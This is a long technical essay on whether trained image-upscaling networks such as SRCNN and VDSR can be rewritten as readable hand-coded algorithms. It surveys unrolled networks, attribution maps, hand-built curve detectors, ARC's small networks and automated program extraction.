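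Also, the comparison with sparse coding holds strictly only if the second layer's filters are 1×1, because larger filters mix neighbouring patches. But the score for threefold enlargement on Set5 improves with filter size, from 32.52 dB with 1×1 filters to 32.66 dB with 3×3 and 32.75 dB with 5×5. Dong and colleagues used the 5×5 version, which has 57,184 weights, in their main comparisons.

Sparse coding also takes many rounds, as in the two-pixel example, whereas SRCNN makes a single pass. SRCNN's training doesn't require most of the code to be zero either, so the shared layout doesn't show that the trained weights do sparse coding. A direct test would compare the 32 numbers for each patch with the code that an ordinary solver finds.

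The three-step account does little to explain VDSR, which has seventeen more layers than SRCNN. Dong and colleagues tried adding layers to SRCNN and found no reliable benefit, possibly because the deeper versions were hard to train. If VDSR does use something like sparse coding, its middle layers plausibly carry out successive rounds of it.

### Unrolling an algorithm into a network

Wang and colleagues built a network on that principle. They wrote out the rounds of sparse coding as consecutive layers, a technique called unrolling, and trained all the constants together. Their network extracts 100 measurements from each 9×9 patch, computes a code with 128 entries, and rebuilds a sharp 5×5 patch. They used one repeated stage because using three improved the score by less than 0.1 dB.

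Before training, when its constants are set from the older method's dictionaries, the network reproduces that method's results almost exactly. After training, Wang and colleagues write, it "can no longer be converted to an equivalent sparse coding model". One possible reason is that training adjusts W and S separately. The classical formulas derive both from one dictionary, and there may be no dictionary that produces the trained pair.

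Training raised the score for threefold enlargement on Set5 from 31.42 dB with the original sparse-coding method to 32.87 dB with the network. The known starting point also helped. The network needed less than 1% as many training steps as SRCNN to reach the same score, and its smallest version scored higher than the largest SRCNN while using about a fifth as many parameters. At twofold enlargement, the network reached 36.93 dB, 0.6 dB below VDSR.

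The network's first layer stayed readable because its four trainable filters started as simple detectors of differences in brightness and barely changed during training. Training a second version in which W and S must come from a single dictionary, and comparing its score with the original's, would show how much quality depends on breaking the correspondence between them.

### USRNet and its denoiser

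USRNet, from Zhang, Van Gool and Timofte (2020), in *Deep Unfolding Network for Image Super-Resolution*, unrolls a different algorithm. It starts from an explicit account of how the small image y arose from the large image x. A known filter k blurred x, the camera or program kept one pixel from each block, and noise of level σ crept in. The algorithm looks for the x that minimises

‖y − (x ∗ k)↓‖² / (2σ²) + λΦ(x)

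The first term measures how badly x disagrees with the small image once it has been blurred and shrunk. Φ(x) measures how unlike a natural picture x is. USRNet alternates between the two terms for eight rounds:

1. The data step finds an image that agrees better with y without moving far from the current estimate. This has an exact formula with no trained constants.
2. The prior step makes the result look more like a natural picture. Mathematically this is the same problem as removing noise, so a trained denoising network does it.

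A third, very small network sets the balance between the steps in each round.

The data step is a hand-written rule related to iterative back-projection, and it contributes a lot. In tests with four kinds of motion blur at twofold enlargement, USRNet averaged 30.7 dB, compared with 20.8 dB for RCAN, a strong network trained only on pictures shrunk with bicubic interpolation. The comparison favours USRNet because it receives the blur filter as an input, but the data step is designed to use that information. USRNet also beats VDSR on ordinary bicubic test pictures, by 0.52 dB on Set14 and 1.02 dB on Urban100.

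The prior step contains nearly all the trained constants, and the algorithm does not explain how they work. The denoiser has 512 channels at its coarsest scale, and a single 3×3 convolution with 512 input and 512 output channels has 2,359,296 weights, three and a half times as many as all of VDSR.

Zhang and colleagues inspected the images between rounds and found that, as intended, the data step removed blur and the denoiser left it alone. Besides removing noise, the denoiser added fine detail, which they attributed to its training for this particular task. Describing that step as "remove the noise" therefore leaves out the part that matters most for upscaling.

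### Attempts to open the remaining modules

Two papers from late 2025 discuss this weakness. In *Physically Interpretable Multi-Degradation Image Restoration via Deep Unfolding and Explainable Convolution*, Gao, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue that each step of earlier unrolled networks is still largely a "black box". Their network, InterIR, replaces ordinary convolutions with what they call explainable ones. For each channel, it marks where the value exceeds a trained threshold. It then shrinks this map to the size of the filter, normalises it, and multiplies the filter's weights by the result.

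The map shows which regions affected the filter, but it does not explain the filter itself. It can change the filter only to a limited extent. The shrunken map's values lie between 0 and 1, and the normalisation is a softmax, so no weight can gain more than a factor of e (about 2.7) relative to another. There is also no obvious reason why activity in the top left of a picture should strengthen the top-left weight of a filter that the network then applies everywhere.

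The new convolution raised the score of the network that Gao and colleagues started from, from 29.11 to 29.83 dB. This is evidence of better quality, but it doesn't show whether people understand the network any better. They also replaced some of the algorithm's exact calculations with trained ones, which raised the score further. As with sparse coding, quality rose as the network moved away from the algorithm it came from. Their main tests covered haze, rain and noise, not enlargement.

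*KANO* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2025) replaces some of the trained modules with sums of adjustable curves. A person can plot each curve, as with the single-input tables of ShiftLUT. One group of curves estimates the blur filter, and another fits the smooth part of the picture. A conventional U-shaped network supplies the rest, mostly edges and texture.

The hardest part of the job therefore remains unexplained. The curves did not reduce image quality. On two sets of images with many colour bands, they scored 0.01 to 0.11 dB higher than the best conventional module that Li, Hong and colleagues tried in their place.

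All four unrolled networks were built from algorithms, so their designers can say what each module is supposed to do. A rewrite of VDSR has to go the other way, from a network to an algorithm. VDSR's eighteen middle layers all have the same shape. If their weights are also similar once their channels are put in matching order, that would suggest the network repeats one step. Otherwise, there could still be an algorithm, but it would need a separate description for every layer.

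### Local attribution maps

VDSR and most other upscalers were not designed to such a plan, so researchers have to infer what the layers compute from how the network behaves. In *Interpreting Super-Resolution Networks with Local Attribution Maps*, Gu and Dong (2020) asked which pixels of the small image a network uses to produce the detail in one part of the large image.

The gradient, which gives the exact filter for a frozen network, can mislead here. Suppose a network's output is the smaller of x and 10. At x = 50 the gradient is zero, although the output would fall to zero without x. Gu and Dong therefore add up gradients along a path:

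1. They choose a 16×16 patch of the enlarged picture and measure the edges and texture in it by adding up the changes in brightness.
2. They blur the small image until its fine detail disappears.
3. They remove the blur in about 100 steps. At each step they multiply the gradient for every input pixel by the change in that pixel.
4. They add up the products for each pixel, which gives its share of the detail in the patch.

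In the simple example, a path from 0 to 50 gives x a total of 10, which is correct. For a real network, the shares add up to the detail in the patch with the sharp input minus the detail with the blurred input.

Gu and Dong used a diffusion index to measure how widely the influence spreads. They calculated it from the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. If a few pixels shared all the influence equally, the index would equal the percentage of all pixels that they make up. Gu and Dong tested 48 networks at fourfold enlargement on 150 difficult pictures. The table shows six of the networks.

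| Network | Receptive field | Diffusion index | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSRCNN | 17×17 | 0.80 | 20.30 |
| CARN | 45×45 | 1.81 | 21.27 |
| EDSR | 75×75 | 2.98 | 20.96 |
| RRDBNet | 703×703 | 13.42 | 20.96 |
| RCAN | Whole image | 16.60 | 22.20 |
| SAN | Whole image | 18.64 | 22.55 |

Across all 48 networks, the correlation between PSNR and the logarithm of the index was above 0.8. Gu and Dong conclude that networks that draw on more pixels tend to produce better results. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because 30 of the networks were larger and smaller versions of two designs, and a larger network may do better for other reasons. The table also has exceptions. RRDBNet and EDSR score the same, although RRDBNet's index is more than four times as high, and CARN scores higher than both with a lower index than either. In one example, SAN drew on a wide area and still produced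 the wrong texture.

EDSR could draw on a 75×75 block of pixels, but by this index their influence on its output was as concentrated as if 3% of them had shared it equally and the rest had none. VDSR was not tested, but if influence is similarly concentrated in that network, a hand-written program might ignore much of VDSR's 41×41 block with little loss.

The networks also used wide areas for regular stripes or grids, such as the windows of a building, and narrow areas for people and animals. A readable program may therefore need a rule for continuing repeated patterns but no rule for recognising a face. The maps don't prove this, because a network could recognise an eye from a small area.

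### Causal effect maps

An attribution map shows which pixels influence a result but not whether they improve it. To test this, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Low-level Vision Models with Causal Effect Maps*, change one part of the input picture at a time and record whether the network restores a chosen area better or worse. A region has a positive effect if the network does worse without it and a negative effect if the network does better.

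A later study found that using more of the picture does not always help, which qualifies the correlation in the earlier study. In noise removal, mechanisms that draw on the whole image brought little benefit. Training one network for several tasks made it rely more on nearby pixels. Someone rewriting VDSR would have to decide whether to include regions that have a negative effect. A program that ignores them might score better than the network, but a program meant to match the network's output would have to include them.

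### Filters for blur and noise

Both kinds of map describe the input but don't show what happens inside the network. *Finding Discriminative Filters for Specific Degradations in Blind Super-Resolution* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) looks inside upscalers that handle blurred or noisy pictures without information about what is wrong with them. Its method, FAIG, compares two networks with the same layout. One handles only clean small images. The other starts from the first one's weights and continues training on blurred and noisy images.

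FAIG moves the weights gradually from the first network to the second and adds up how much each filter's change reduces the error on, say, blurred pictures. This is the same calculation as in a local attribution map, applied to filters instead of pixels. About 1% of the filters accounted for most of the ability to remove a given fault. Resetting the filters for blur to their original weights left the network largely unable to remove blur but still able to remove noise.

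This is stronger evidence about mechanism than a map of pixels, because it comes from changing the network and predicting what will break. However, it locates a function without explaining it, so a programmer would know which filters remove blur but not how. VDSR was trained on clean images, so it may have no such filters. The waifu2x models that remove noise are better candidates, provided a noise-removing model and an enlarging model share starting weights.

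### Features that encode the type of damage

In *Discovering Distinctive "Semantics" in Super-Resolution Networks*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) plotted the values in the deep layers of several upscalers so that pictures with similar values appeared close together. The pictures grouped by type of damage, such as blur or noise, whereas a similar plot for an image classifier groups pictures by content, with dogs near other dogs.

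The grouping depended on the type of network, and appeared in those that predict a residual, as VDSR does, and in GAN-based ones like the photo models of waifu2x. VDSR might therefore have channels that respond to blur or noise, even though it is meant to add detail. Gao and colleagues published a similar plot for InterIR, in which combinations of haze, rain and noise formed clearer groups than in the network InterIR was based on.

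Such plots compress thousands of numbers into two and can exaggerate the gaps between groups. They also show only that the information is present, and later layers may not use it. To check whether they do, an investigator could alter the values that separate the groups and see whether the network starts to treat a clean picture as a noisy one.

### Why a single unit can be hard to read

The next step is to name what each channel responds to. For years, many researchers doubted that this would work. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

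The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a combination of units. Suppose two units have to represent three patterns:

| Pattern | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal edge | 1 | 0 |
| Vertical edge | 0 | 1 |
| Grass | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Unit 1 responds to both horizontal edges and grass, which have little in common, but a later layer can separate them by also using unit 2. ReLU(unit 1 + unit 2 − 1) is 0.4 for grass and 0 for either edge alone. If both edges appear together, the result is 1, so a corner registers as grass. Superposition therefore works best when the patterns rarely occur together.

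VDSR has 64 channels in each layer and scores higher than A+, which uses 1,024 stored patterns, so it would not be surprising if unrelated patterns shared some channels. But a few channels can also describe many patterns without mixing unrelated ones. For instance, two numbers can record an edge's angle and strength, which covers thousands of different edges.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out a further difficulty with images in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*: language models work with separate words, whereas images are continuous and their meanings run together. A unit that responds to slightly curved edges at about 30 degrees may have one clear function but no short name.

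A common remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses a layer's activity as a sum of a few entries from a larger dictionary. Ideally, each entry stands for one concept. This applies the idea behind sparse coding to the activity inside a network instead of to patches of a picture. However, the autoencoder would add many fitted constants to a hand-written algorithm, and it reconstructs the layer only approximately.

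The choice of examples can also mislead. Researchers often interpret a unit by looking at the pictures that activate it above some threshold. Zhou and colleagues show that many of these pictures may only just pass, so a small change in the threshold can change the interpretation. They recommend favouring examples more as their activation increases, instead of using a cut-off. They tested this on features from DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, rather than an upscaler, but the same precaution would apply to VDSR.

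### The case for readable neurons

Recent work is more optimistic about single neurons. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons can be understood as they are. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic researchers found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

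The Anthropic finding is compatible with the neuron for cats and cars, because that neuron can respond to a cat in one picture and a car in another without contributing both at the same time. A hand-written program could manage this kind of mixture, but it would need a rule for determining from the surrounding activity which meaning applies.

VDSR uses ReLUs, which never output negative values, so counting positive and negative activations separately makes no difference. It could matter for waifu2x's upconv_7, which uses leaky ReLUs, because a channel might serve one function when its output is positive and another when it is negative.

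Cammarata's figure comes from a language model, and nobody appears to have made a similar count for an upscaling network. The count would be practical, because VDSR has only 1,216 channels with ReLUs and upconv_7 has 624. At ten minutes per channel, one person could examine all of VDSR's channels in about 200 hours. If most channels had one recognisable function, the investigator could rewrite the network one channel at a time. If the early layers were readable but the middle ones were not, as in SRCNN, the count would still show where to try a sparse autoencoder.

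## Trained networks that people have rebuilt by hand

Even if every channel had a clear function, a programmer would still need to know how the weights combine one layer's channels into the next. In the 2020 slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah therefore divides reverse engineering into two difficult steps, understanding all the neurons (called channels in the description of VDSR) and then understanding the weights that connect them. One way to test both steps is to set the weights of an empty network by hand and see whether it behaves like the trained one. Olah's team did this for part of an image classifier, and others have since done it for much smaller networks.

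### Ten neurons that respond to curves

An early layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 has ten neurons that respond to curves, although nobody trained the network to find curves. According to *Curve Detectors*, each neuron responds most strongly to curves at one orientation, and together the ten cover nearly the full circle.

Nick Cammarata tested one of these neurons by sorting more than 800 pictures by hand without seeing how strongly it had responded to them. The strongest responses reliably came from curves. The neuron was active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly. When pictures were weighted by response strength, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. Many of the remaining pictures contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

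The team also drew artificial curves to vary one property at a time. Colour and brightness made little difference, but a barely visible change in angle or curvature could shift the response by several standard deviations. A simple hand-written rule would probably lack these jumps, so it could serve the same purpose as the neuron without matching its output exactly.

### Filling in the weights with a program

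Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, worked out how the network builds these detectors. As Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, recounts, they looked at which earlier neurons had the strongest connections to each neuron, gave the neurons labels and sorted them into families. This led to a description in four steps:

1. Gabor filters, which are small striped patterns, respond to edges at particular angles.
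2. Combinations of these filters form rough line detectors.
3. The rough detectors combine into better line detectors and detectors of small curves.
4. Lines and small curves combine into the ten curve detectors.

The weights between neurons are readable once we know what each neuron detects. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) show the 5×5 grid of weights from a small-curve detector to a full curve detector with the same orientation. The large positive weights form an arc, so the full curve detector responds most strongly when short curved pieces line up along that arc. The detectors for other orientations are rotated copies of the same design, which reduces the amount to explain by a factor of about 50.

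Olah then wrote a small Python program to fill in the weights of an empty network, and Cammarata extended it for the article. The program set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers. In this clean-room version, the weights came from the explanation and not from InceptionV1's file.

### How closely the copy matched

Cammarata and colleagues showed the same drawn curves to the trained network and the hand-coded one, and found that the hand-coded neurons approximated the originals across a range of sizes and orientations. The hand-coded neurons were less robust to colour and texture. Interpretability researcher Neel Nanda writes in *200 COP in MI* that inserting them into InceptionV1 "(mostly)" recovered its original performance, but gives no figure. He lists improving the hand-coded curve detectors, for instance by including colour, as an open problem.

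Measuring how well hand-written replacements work would require the network's score with the original neurons and its score with those neurons deleted. Suppose that deleting a group of channels lowered VDSR's score from 37.53 to 36.53 dB, and hand-written replacements raised it to 37.33 dB. The replacements would have restored 80% of the loss. Without the score after deletion, it would be hard to tell how much the replacements helped, because the network might score almost as high without them.

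Rabiza concludes that the experiment accurately captured how the curve circuit is organised. That seems right for the main steps, since the copy was built in the same stages as the original, but not for the whole circuit. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they do not understand the role of many smaller weights. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) also used sparse autoencoders to find further curve detectors, spread over several neurons, that fill gaps in the original set of ten.

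VDSR may build its corrections in a similar way. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that a vision transformer, a very different kind of network, also combines colour contrasts into lines and lines into curves. But both networks learned to recognise objects. An upscaler has to place edges precisely, not just detect them, so it might need different intermediate steps.

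### A ten-parameter network explained in full

The curve detectors are a small part of InceptionV1. In the 2020 slides, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, and challenged researchers to understand a single non-trivial network completely. *AlgZoo* is a collection of small networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that looks for mathematical explanations of what networks do. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, few enough to make understanding one completely seem easy.

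The models that ARC has studied most find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They take in one number at a time and update a few hidden ReLU units. At the end they score every position, and the highest-scoring one is their answer. The table shows the accuracy of three of these models and of a version that ARC built by hand.

| Numbers in the sequence | Hidden units | Parameters | Trained accuracy | Hand-built accuracy |
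|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 hidden units) |

With two numbers, x and y, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. The hand-built version first calculates u = ReLU(x) and v = ReLU(−x). When y arrives, it replaces them with

u′ = ReLU(y − u + v) and v′ = ReLU(u − v − y)

The first position's score is u′ − v′, and the second's is v′ − u′. Since u − v always equals x, the first score is y − x. For 3 and 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

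The trained network has the same arrangement of positive and negative weights, but they don't cancel exactly. Its behaviour splits into six linear pieces, because the sign of x determines which unit is on after the first number, and either unit or both can be on after the second (2 × 3 = 6). In each piece, the second score minus the first is px − qy for some positive weights p and q. The answer is right whenever this has the same sign as x − y.

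In four of the pieces, p and q differ, but x and y are never close enough for the difference to change the answer. In the other two, both units are on and x and y can be nearly equal. There p and q agree to within about one part in 2,048, so the network fails only when x and y are almost equal. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate, so the explanation covers the network's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

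### From 32 parameters to 432

Examining every piece works for a sequence of two numbers, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the sequence's length. For the 32-parameter network, ARC shortened the work by finding parts that were approximately mirror images of each other. ARC considers this network more or less understood, but is less sure of this than it is for the smallest network.

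The 432-parameter network was too large for this approach, so the researchers looked for hidden units with a recognisable purpose, much as Olah's team had done. They found a pair, here called A and B, that together keep track of the largest number so far:

A′ = ReLU(A + B)

B′ = ReLU(x − A − B)

A′ is the previous maximum, and B′ is the amount by which the new number x exceeds it, or zero if it doesn't. For the sequence 3, 1, 5, starting from zero, the pair (A′, B′) is (0, 3), then (3, 0), then (3, 2). The sums are 3, 3 and 5, the largest number so far at each step.

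Three more units build on this pair. One calculates how far the newest number is below the record. The other two do the same but leave one earlier number out of the record. This helps with the task because the maximum falls only when the largest number is left out, and it falls to the second-largest. For 4, 9, 7, leaving out each number in turn gives maxima of 9, 7 and 9.

The formulas are approximate and cover only five of the sixteen units. Most of the other eleven have many strong connections, so they cannot be separated in the same way. ARC also hasn't worked out how the formulas' small errors affect the final answer.

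### A better network that works differently

ARC nevertheless turned the leave-one-out idea into a complete algorithm. Its hand-built network uses 22 hidden units to calculate all ten leave-one-out maxima and is 99% accurate, compared with 95.3% for the trained network. The trained network has only 16 units, so it cannot contain a unit-for-unit copy of this design, and ARC could not match most of those 16 units to units in the hand-built version.

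The hand-built network is wrong on 1% of sequences and the trained one on 4.7%, so the hand-built network more than meets the standard for a quality match. It isn't an output match, because the two must disagree on at least 3.7% of sequences. A programmer with only the hand-built version could not predict which sequences the trained network gets wrong.

The same could happen with an upscaler. Someone might find a few readable channels in VDSR, generalise the idea behind them and write a program with a higher PSNR without understanding the rest of the network.

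People already know how to find the second-largest number in a list, so ARC's researchers could use that knowledge to fill gaps in their understanding of the network. Gaps in an account of VDSR would be harder to fill, because nobody has a correct procedure for recovering the detail missing from a small photograph.

### Progress on ARC's challenge

ARC does not count the 432-parameter network as understood until someone can calculate its accuracy from the weights. The method must be at least as accurate as testing the network on random sequences with the same amount of computation. ARC says it would consider success a major research breakthrough.

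One reader of the post closely approximated four of the hidden units with a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, where the weights depended on how long ago the largest had appeared. Another worked out which ReLUs are on at each step and multiplied the steps together into one linear formula, the same reduction that gives VDSR's exact filters. This reader also found that deleting almost any unit greatly reduced accuracy, so the eleven unexplained units do contribute to it.

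Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, asked one of them to turn the argument into an estimate of accuracy, which would mean deriving the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. In a later comment, apparently about the same challenge, Hilton recalled no specific work on the models in the previous six months apart from the replies, and called the progress "fairly marginal". ARC has meanwhile started a contest on networks with random weights, with $50,000 in prizes for the first phase. Hilton explained that a contest on trained networks is harder to design because entrants could fit a formula to many examples without analysing how any of them works.

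### Modular addition

Modular addition is addition that wraps round, as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. It has become a standard test for reverse engineering because the task is exact and the networks are small. With 113 numbers, for example, there are only 12,769 pairs to add, so a researcher can check the network's answer for every pair.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues published an influential account of a small transformer trained on this task. The network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles with the identity

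cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and a matching one for the sine. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. They add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network does this at several speeds, with some clocks going round many times as the numbers run from 0 to 112, and picks the answer on which they agree best.

Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that networks with slightly different designs can use another method, which they called the pizza. These networks average the positions of the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. For 9 and 5, the average lies at 210°, half of 420°, so doubling its angle gives the right answer. But when the two points are on opposite sides, their average is the centre of the circle, which has no direction, and the network has to rely on its other circles.

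Both methods can produce the correct answer to every question, so matching outputs would not reveal which one a network uses. They differ only in the network's internal values, or in its confidence on pairs that lie opposite each other. The original account could be right about the network it described but not cover all networks that do modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the apparently different solutions are versions of one more abstract algorithm. On this view, part of the dispute is about how much detail an explanation should include.

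The same paper tested how much the exact weights matter. It sorted one network's neurons into clusters and multiplied every weight attached to a cluster by a random factor, typically a change of about 25%. The network's loss, its measure of error in training, stayed stable. Removing two small "fine tuning" clusters also had little effect on accuracy. An explanation could therefore omit those clusters and score almost the same, even though they are part of the network. The same could happen with VDSR, where a channel might affect a few unusual pictures but barely change the average PSNR.

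### A network that people designed

The trading firm Jane Street published a network with all its weights as a puzzle and asked readers to work out what it did. The network had about 2,500 linear layers, and all its weights were whole numbers. People had designed it, so it is not a precedent for explaining a trained network, but the way a student called Alex solved it is relevant.

Alex could read the end of the network quickly. It compared each of 16 numbers with a stored value using

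ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

which is 1 if the whole numbers v and x are equal and 0 otherwise. The rest was much harder. Alex merged units that only passed values along, which reduced the problem from about 2 million units to 75,000, but automatic solvers still could not finish it. The breakthrough came from noticing that the layer widths repeated 32 times and guessing that the network calculated a hash, a scrambled fingerprint of its input. Alex tried several common hash functions and found that MD5 gave the same values.

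The network's output differed from MD5's for inputs longer than 32 characters. Alex matched neurons to the variables in ordinary MD5 code and traced the error to the first seven layers, which stored the input's length incorrectly. Jane Street had not known about the bug. A programmer who tested only short inputs and then replaced the network with standard MD5 code would have had the right general algorithm, but the code would not have reproduced the network's output on longer inputs.

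Recognising a known algorithm was much faster than deriving it from the weights. The same approach could work for VDSR if the network contains something close to sparse coding or edge-directed interpolation. But MD5's output can be checked for an exact match, whereas a trained upscaler might resemble several known methods without being equivalent to any of them.

### Comparing sizes with VDSR

VDSR has 665,921 parameters, about 13 times as many as the curve circuit, which *200 COP in MI* puts at roughly 50,000, and about 1,500 times as many as ARC's network, which has 432. These ratios are a poor guide to difficulty, because people have rebuilt the main steps of the curve circuit but cannot fully explain ARC's much smaller network.

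This is partly because the two teams set different standards. Olah's team accepted an approximate copy and left many small weights unexplained, while ARC wants an explanation that accounts for the network's accuracy. The curve circuit would probably fail ARC's standard too, and the 432-parameter network might count as partly rebuilt by the standard of *Curve Circuits*.

Both networks also reuse weights, which changes the size comparison. ARC's network uses the same weights for each of its ten numbers, so its 16 units make 160 on-off decisions per sequence. VDSR applies its filters at every position, and up to 682,176 on-off decisions can affect one output pixel. By this measure, VDSR is about 4,300 times as large as ARC's network, rather than 1,500 times. But each filter does the same calculation at every position, so a person only has to explain it once. VDSR's training images included rotated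 and mirrored copies, so some of its channels may also be rotated versions of others, like the curve detectors. That would leave fewer than 1,216 separate designs to explain.

Upscaling is also a local task, so an investigator can study VDSR one patch at a time, whereas in ARC's task any of the ten numbers can change the correct answer. Small mistakes matter less in an upscaler. Leaving out a weak connection might change a pixel by a tenth of a grey level, which nobody would see, but a similar error in ARC's network can reverse the order of two close numbers and give the wrong answer.

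Locality is of limited help because even at twofold enlargement, one output pixel depends on 576 pixels of the small image, compared with ten numbers in ARC's task. Small errors can also build up over twenty layers, so a rewrite that is nearly right at every layer could still fail the half-grey-level standard for an output match.

### Upscaling networks

Researchers have partly explained how upscaling networks work. Dong and colleagues named some of SRCNN's first-layer filters, and Xie, Wang and colleagues found filters that remove blur, but neither team set the weights of a replacement by hand. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment that traced a reconstructed image mainly to three layers of a network. This narrows the search, but a programmer would still need to know what those layers calculate.

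Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, observe that most research on reverse-engineering networks addresses only part of the goal, such as locating a feature or finding a circuit. These studies provide no example of a complete upscaler that someone has rebuilt, though they do not rule out that one exists.

SRCNN would be much easier to try rebuilding by hand than VDSR. Its basic version has 8,032 weights, about a sixth as many parameters as the curve circuit, and only two of its three layers have ReLUs. One output pixel depends on 5×5 positions in each of those two layers, with 64 channels in the first and 32 in the second, so at most 25 × 96 = 2,400 ReLU switches affect it. That is 15 times as many as in ARC's 432-parameter network, but only about 1/280 as many as in VDSR.

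## Letting software search for the program

Rebuilding the curve circuit and solving Jane Street's puzzle both required people to notice patterns in the weights, which takes luck as well as time. Software can do some of this work by fitting formulas to parts of a network, simplifying its weights into code, or writing many candidate programs and keeping the best. Nobody appears to have produced a readable VDSR in any of these ways. The successes so far involve small networks, networks designed for the purpose, or programs that don't imitate a network.

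### Symbolic regression

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. A typical program starts with random formulas made of operations such as +, × and exp. It keeps the ones that are accurate and short, combines and alters them, and repeats. The work grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method can handle a few variables but not an image patch.

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, got around this limit in four steps:

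1. Design a network from separate parts, each with a clear role.
2. Train the whole network on data.
3. Record the inputs and outputs of each part and fit a formula to them.
4. Replace the parts with their formulas and refit the constants, so that small errors do not add up.

One of their networks predicted how particles move. Its first part calculates a list of numbers, called a message, for each pair of particles. The network adds up the messages that reach each particle, just as forces add up in physics, and a second part turns the total into an acceleration.

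Searching for each part separately makes the search far smaller. If each of two parts could be any of a billion formulas, there are 10¹⁸ combinations to consider when searching for both together, but only two billion formulas when searching for one part at a time.

The messages also had to be compact. With messages of 100 numbers, the true forces explained only 3% of the variation in the main message components for springs in two dimensions. Adding a penalty for large messages raised this to 100%. The network had learned a rotated copy of the force, and symbolic regression recovered the formula. The penalty did not help with electric charges in two dimensions, where the figure stayed below 1%, but limiting the message to two numbers raised it to 95%.

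Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem with no known formula, predicting how dense a clump of dark matter is from the clumps around it. The formula they extracted had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one designed by hand. In a further test, they left the densest fifth of the clumps out of training.

| | Error on clumps used in training | Error on the densest clumps |
|---|---|---|
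| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula was less accurate than the network on familiar clumps and much more accurate on unfamiliar ones. That is useful to someone who wants a better predictor, but it means the formula's outputs don't match the network's. On the densest clumps, their predictions must differ by at least 0.053 on average.

### What VDSR would need first

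Cranmer and colleagues point out that convolutional networks have less distinct internal structure than theirs. A channel in the middle of VDSR is computed from 576 numbers. There are 31.7 million ways to choose just three of them, before counting the ways to combine them. The formula for a single channel is also already known, since it is a weighted sum followed by a ReLU. An investigator needs a shorter description of what many channels do together.

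One option is to simplify the problem by using fewer inputs and outputs. RAISR's angle, strength and coherence could replace the patch as inputs. The outputs could be the three settings of the edge-following formula proposed earlier for RAISR's table: two widths and an amount of sharpening. The investigator would first find the settings that best fit VDSR's exact filters. Symbolic regression would then look for three formulas with three inputs each, which is a manageable search. The earlier proposal assumed that each setting depends linearly on strength and coherence, but the investigator could drop that assumption here.

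This approach would still fail if the three measurements leave out something important, so the investigator should first check how much VDSR's filters vary within each of RAISR's buckets.

### MIPS

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), a method that automates every step from training a network to writing Python code. It works on small networks that read a list one item at a time.

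1. MIPS trains networks of different sizes and looks for the smallest that does the task perfectly.
2. It simplifies the weights without changing what the network does. Many sets of weights give the same behaviour, so MIPS looks for an equivalent set with more zeros and whole numbers.
3. It records the network's internal values and tries to replace them with integers or bits. For example, 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they become 1, 2, 4 and 5.
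4. Each part of the network is now a lookup table. MIPS searches for a simple formula that reproduces the table and inserts it into a Python template.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model in January 2024, solved 30 when given example inputs and outputs. Between them they solved 43. MIPS had no human code to learn from, but it rediscovered the standard method of carrying a digit when adding binary numbers.

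The task closest to image processing was dithering, which turns a row of grey levels into black and white. GPT-4 Turbo solved it, but MIPS did not. MIPS also failed where a network stored information as continuous quantities, because the third step needs values that fall into clusters. It would probably have the same problem with VDSR, since brightness and edge strength vary continuously.

### Networks built for extraction

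*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) handles continuous quantities by changing the network. In its Discrete Transformer, some parts only copy numbers from one position to another, and the others each combine two numbers. Early in training, a part can read a blend of many numbers, but training gradually restricts it to specific ones, so symbolic regression never has to fit a formula with more than two inputs.

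The method matched MIPS on nearly all the tasks they shared and also worked on five tasks with continuous quantities, such as a moving average. In one task the network had to return the larger of the current number x and the previous number p. The extracted code amounts to:

v = −2.21 × (ReLU(x − p) − 0.12x) − 0.25p

output = 0.88p − 0.45v + 0.12x

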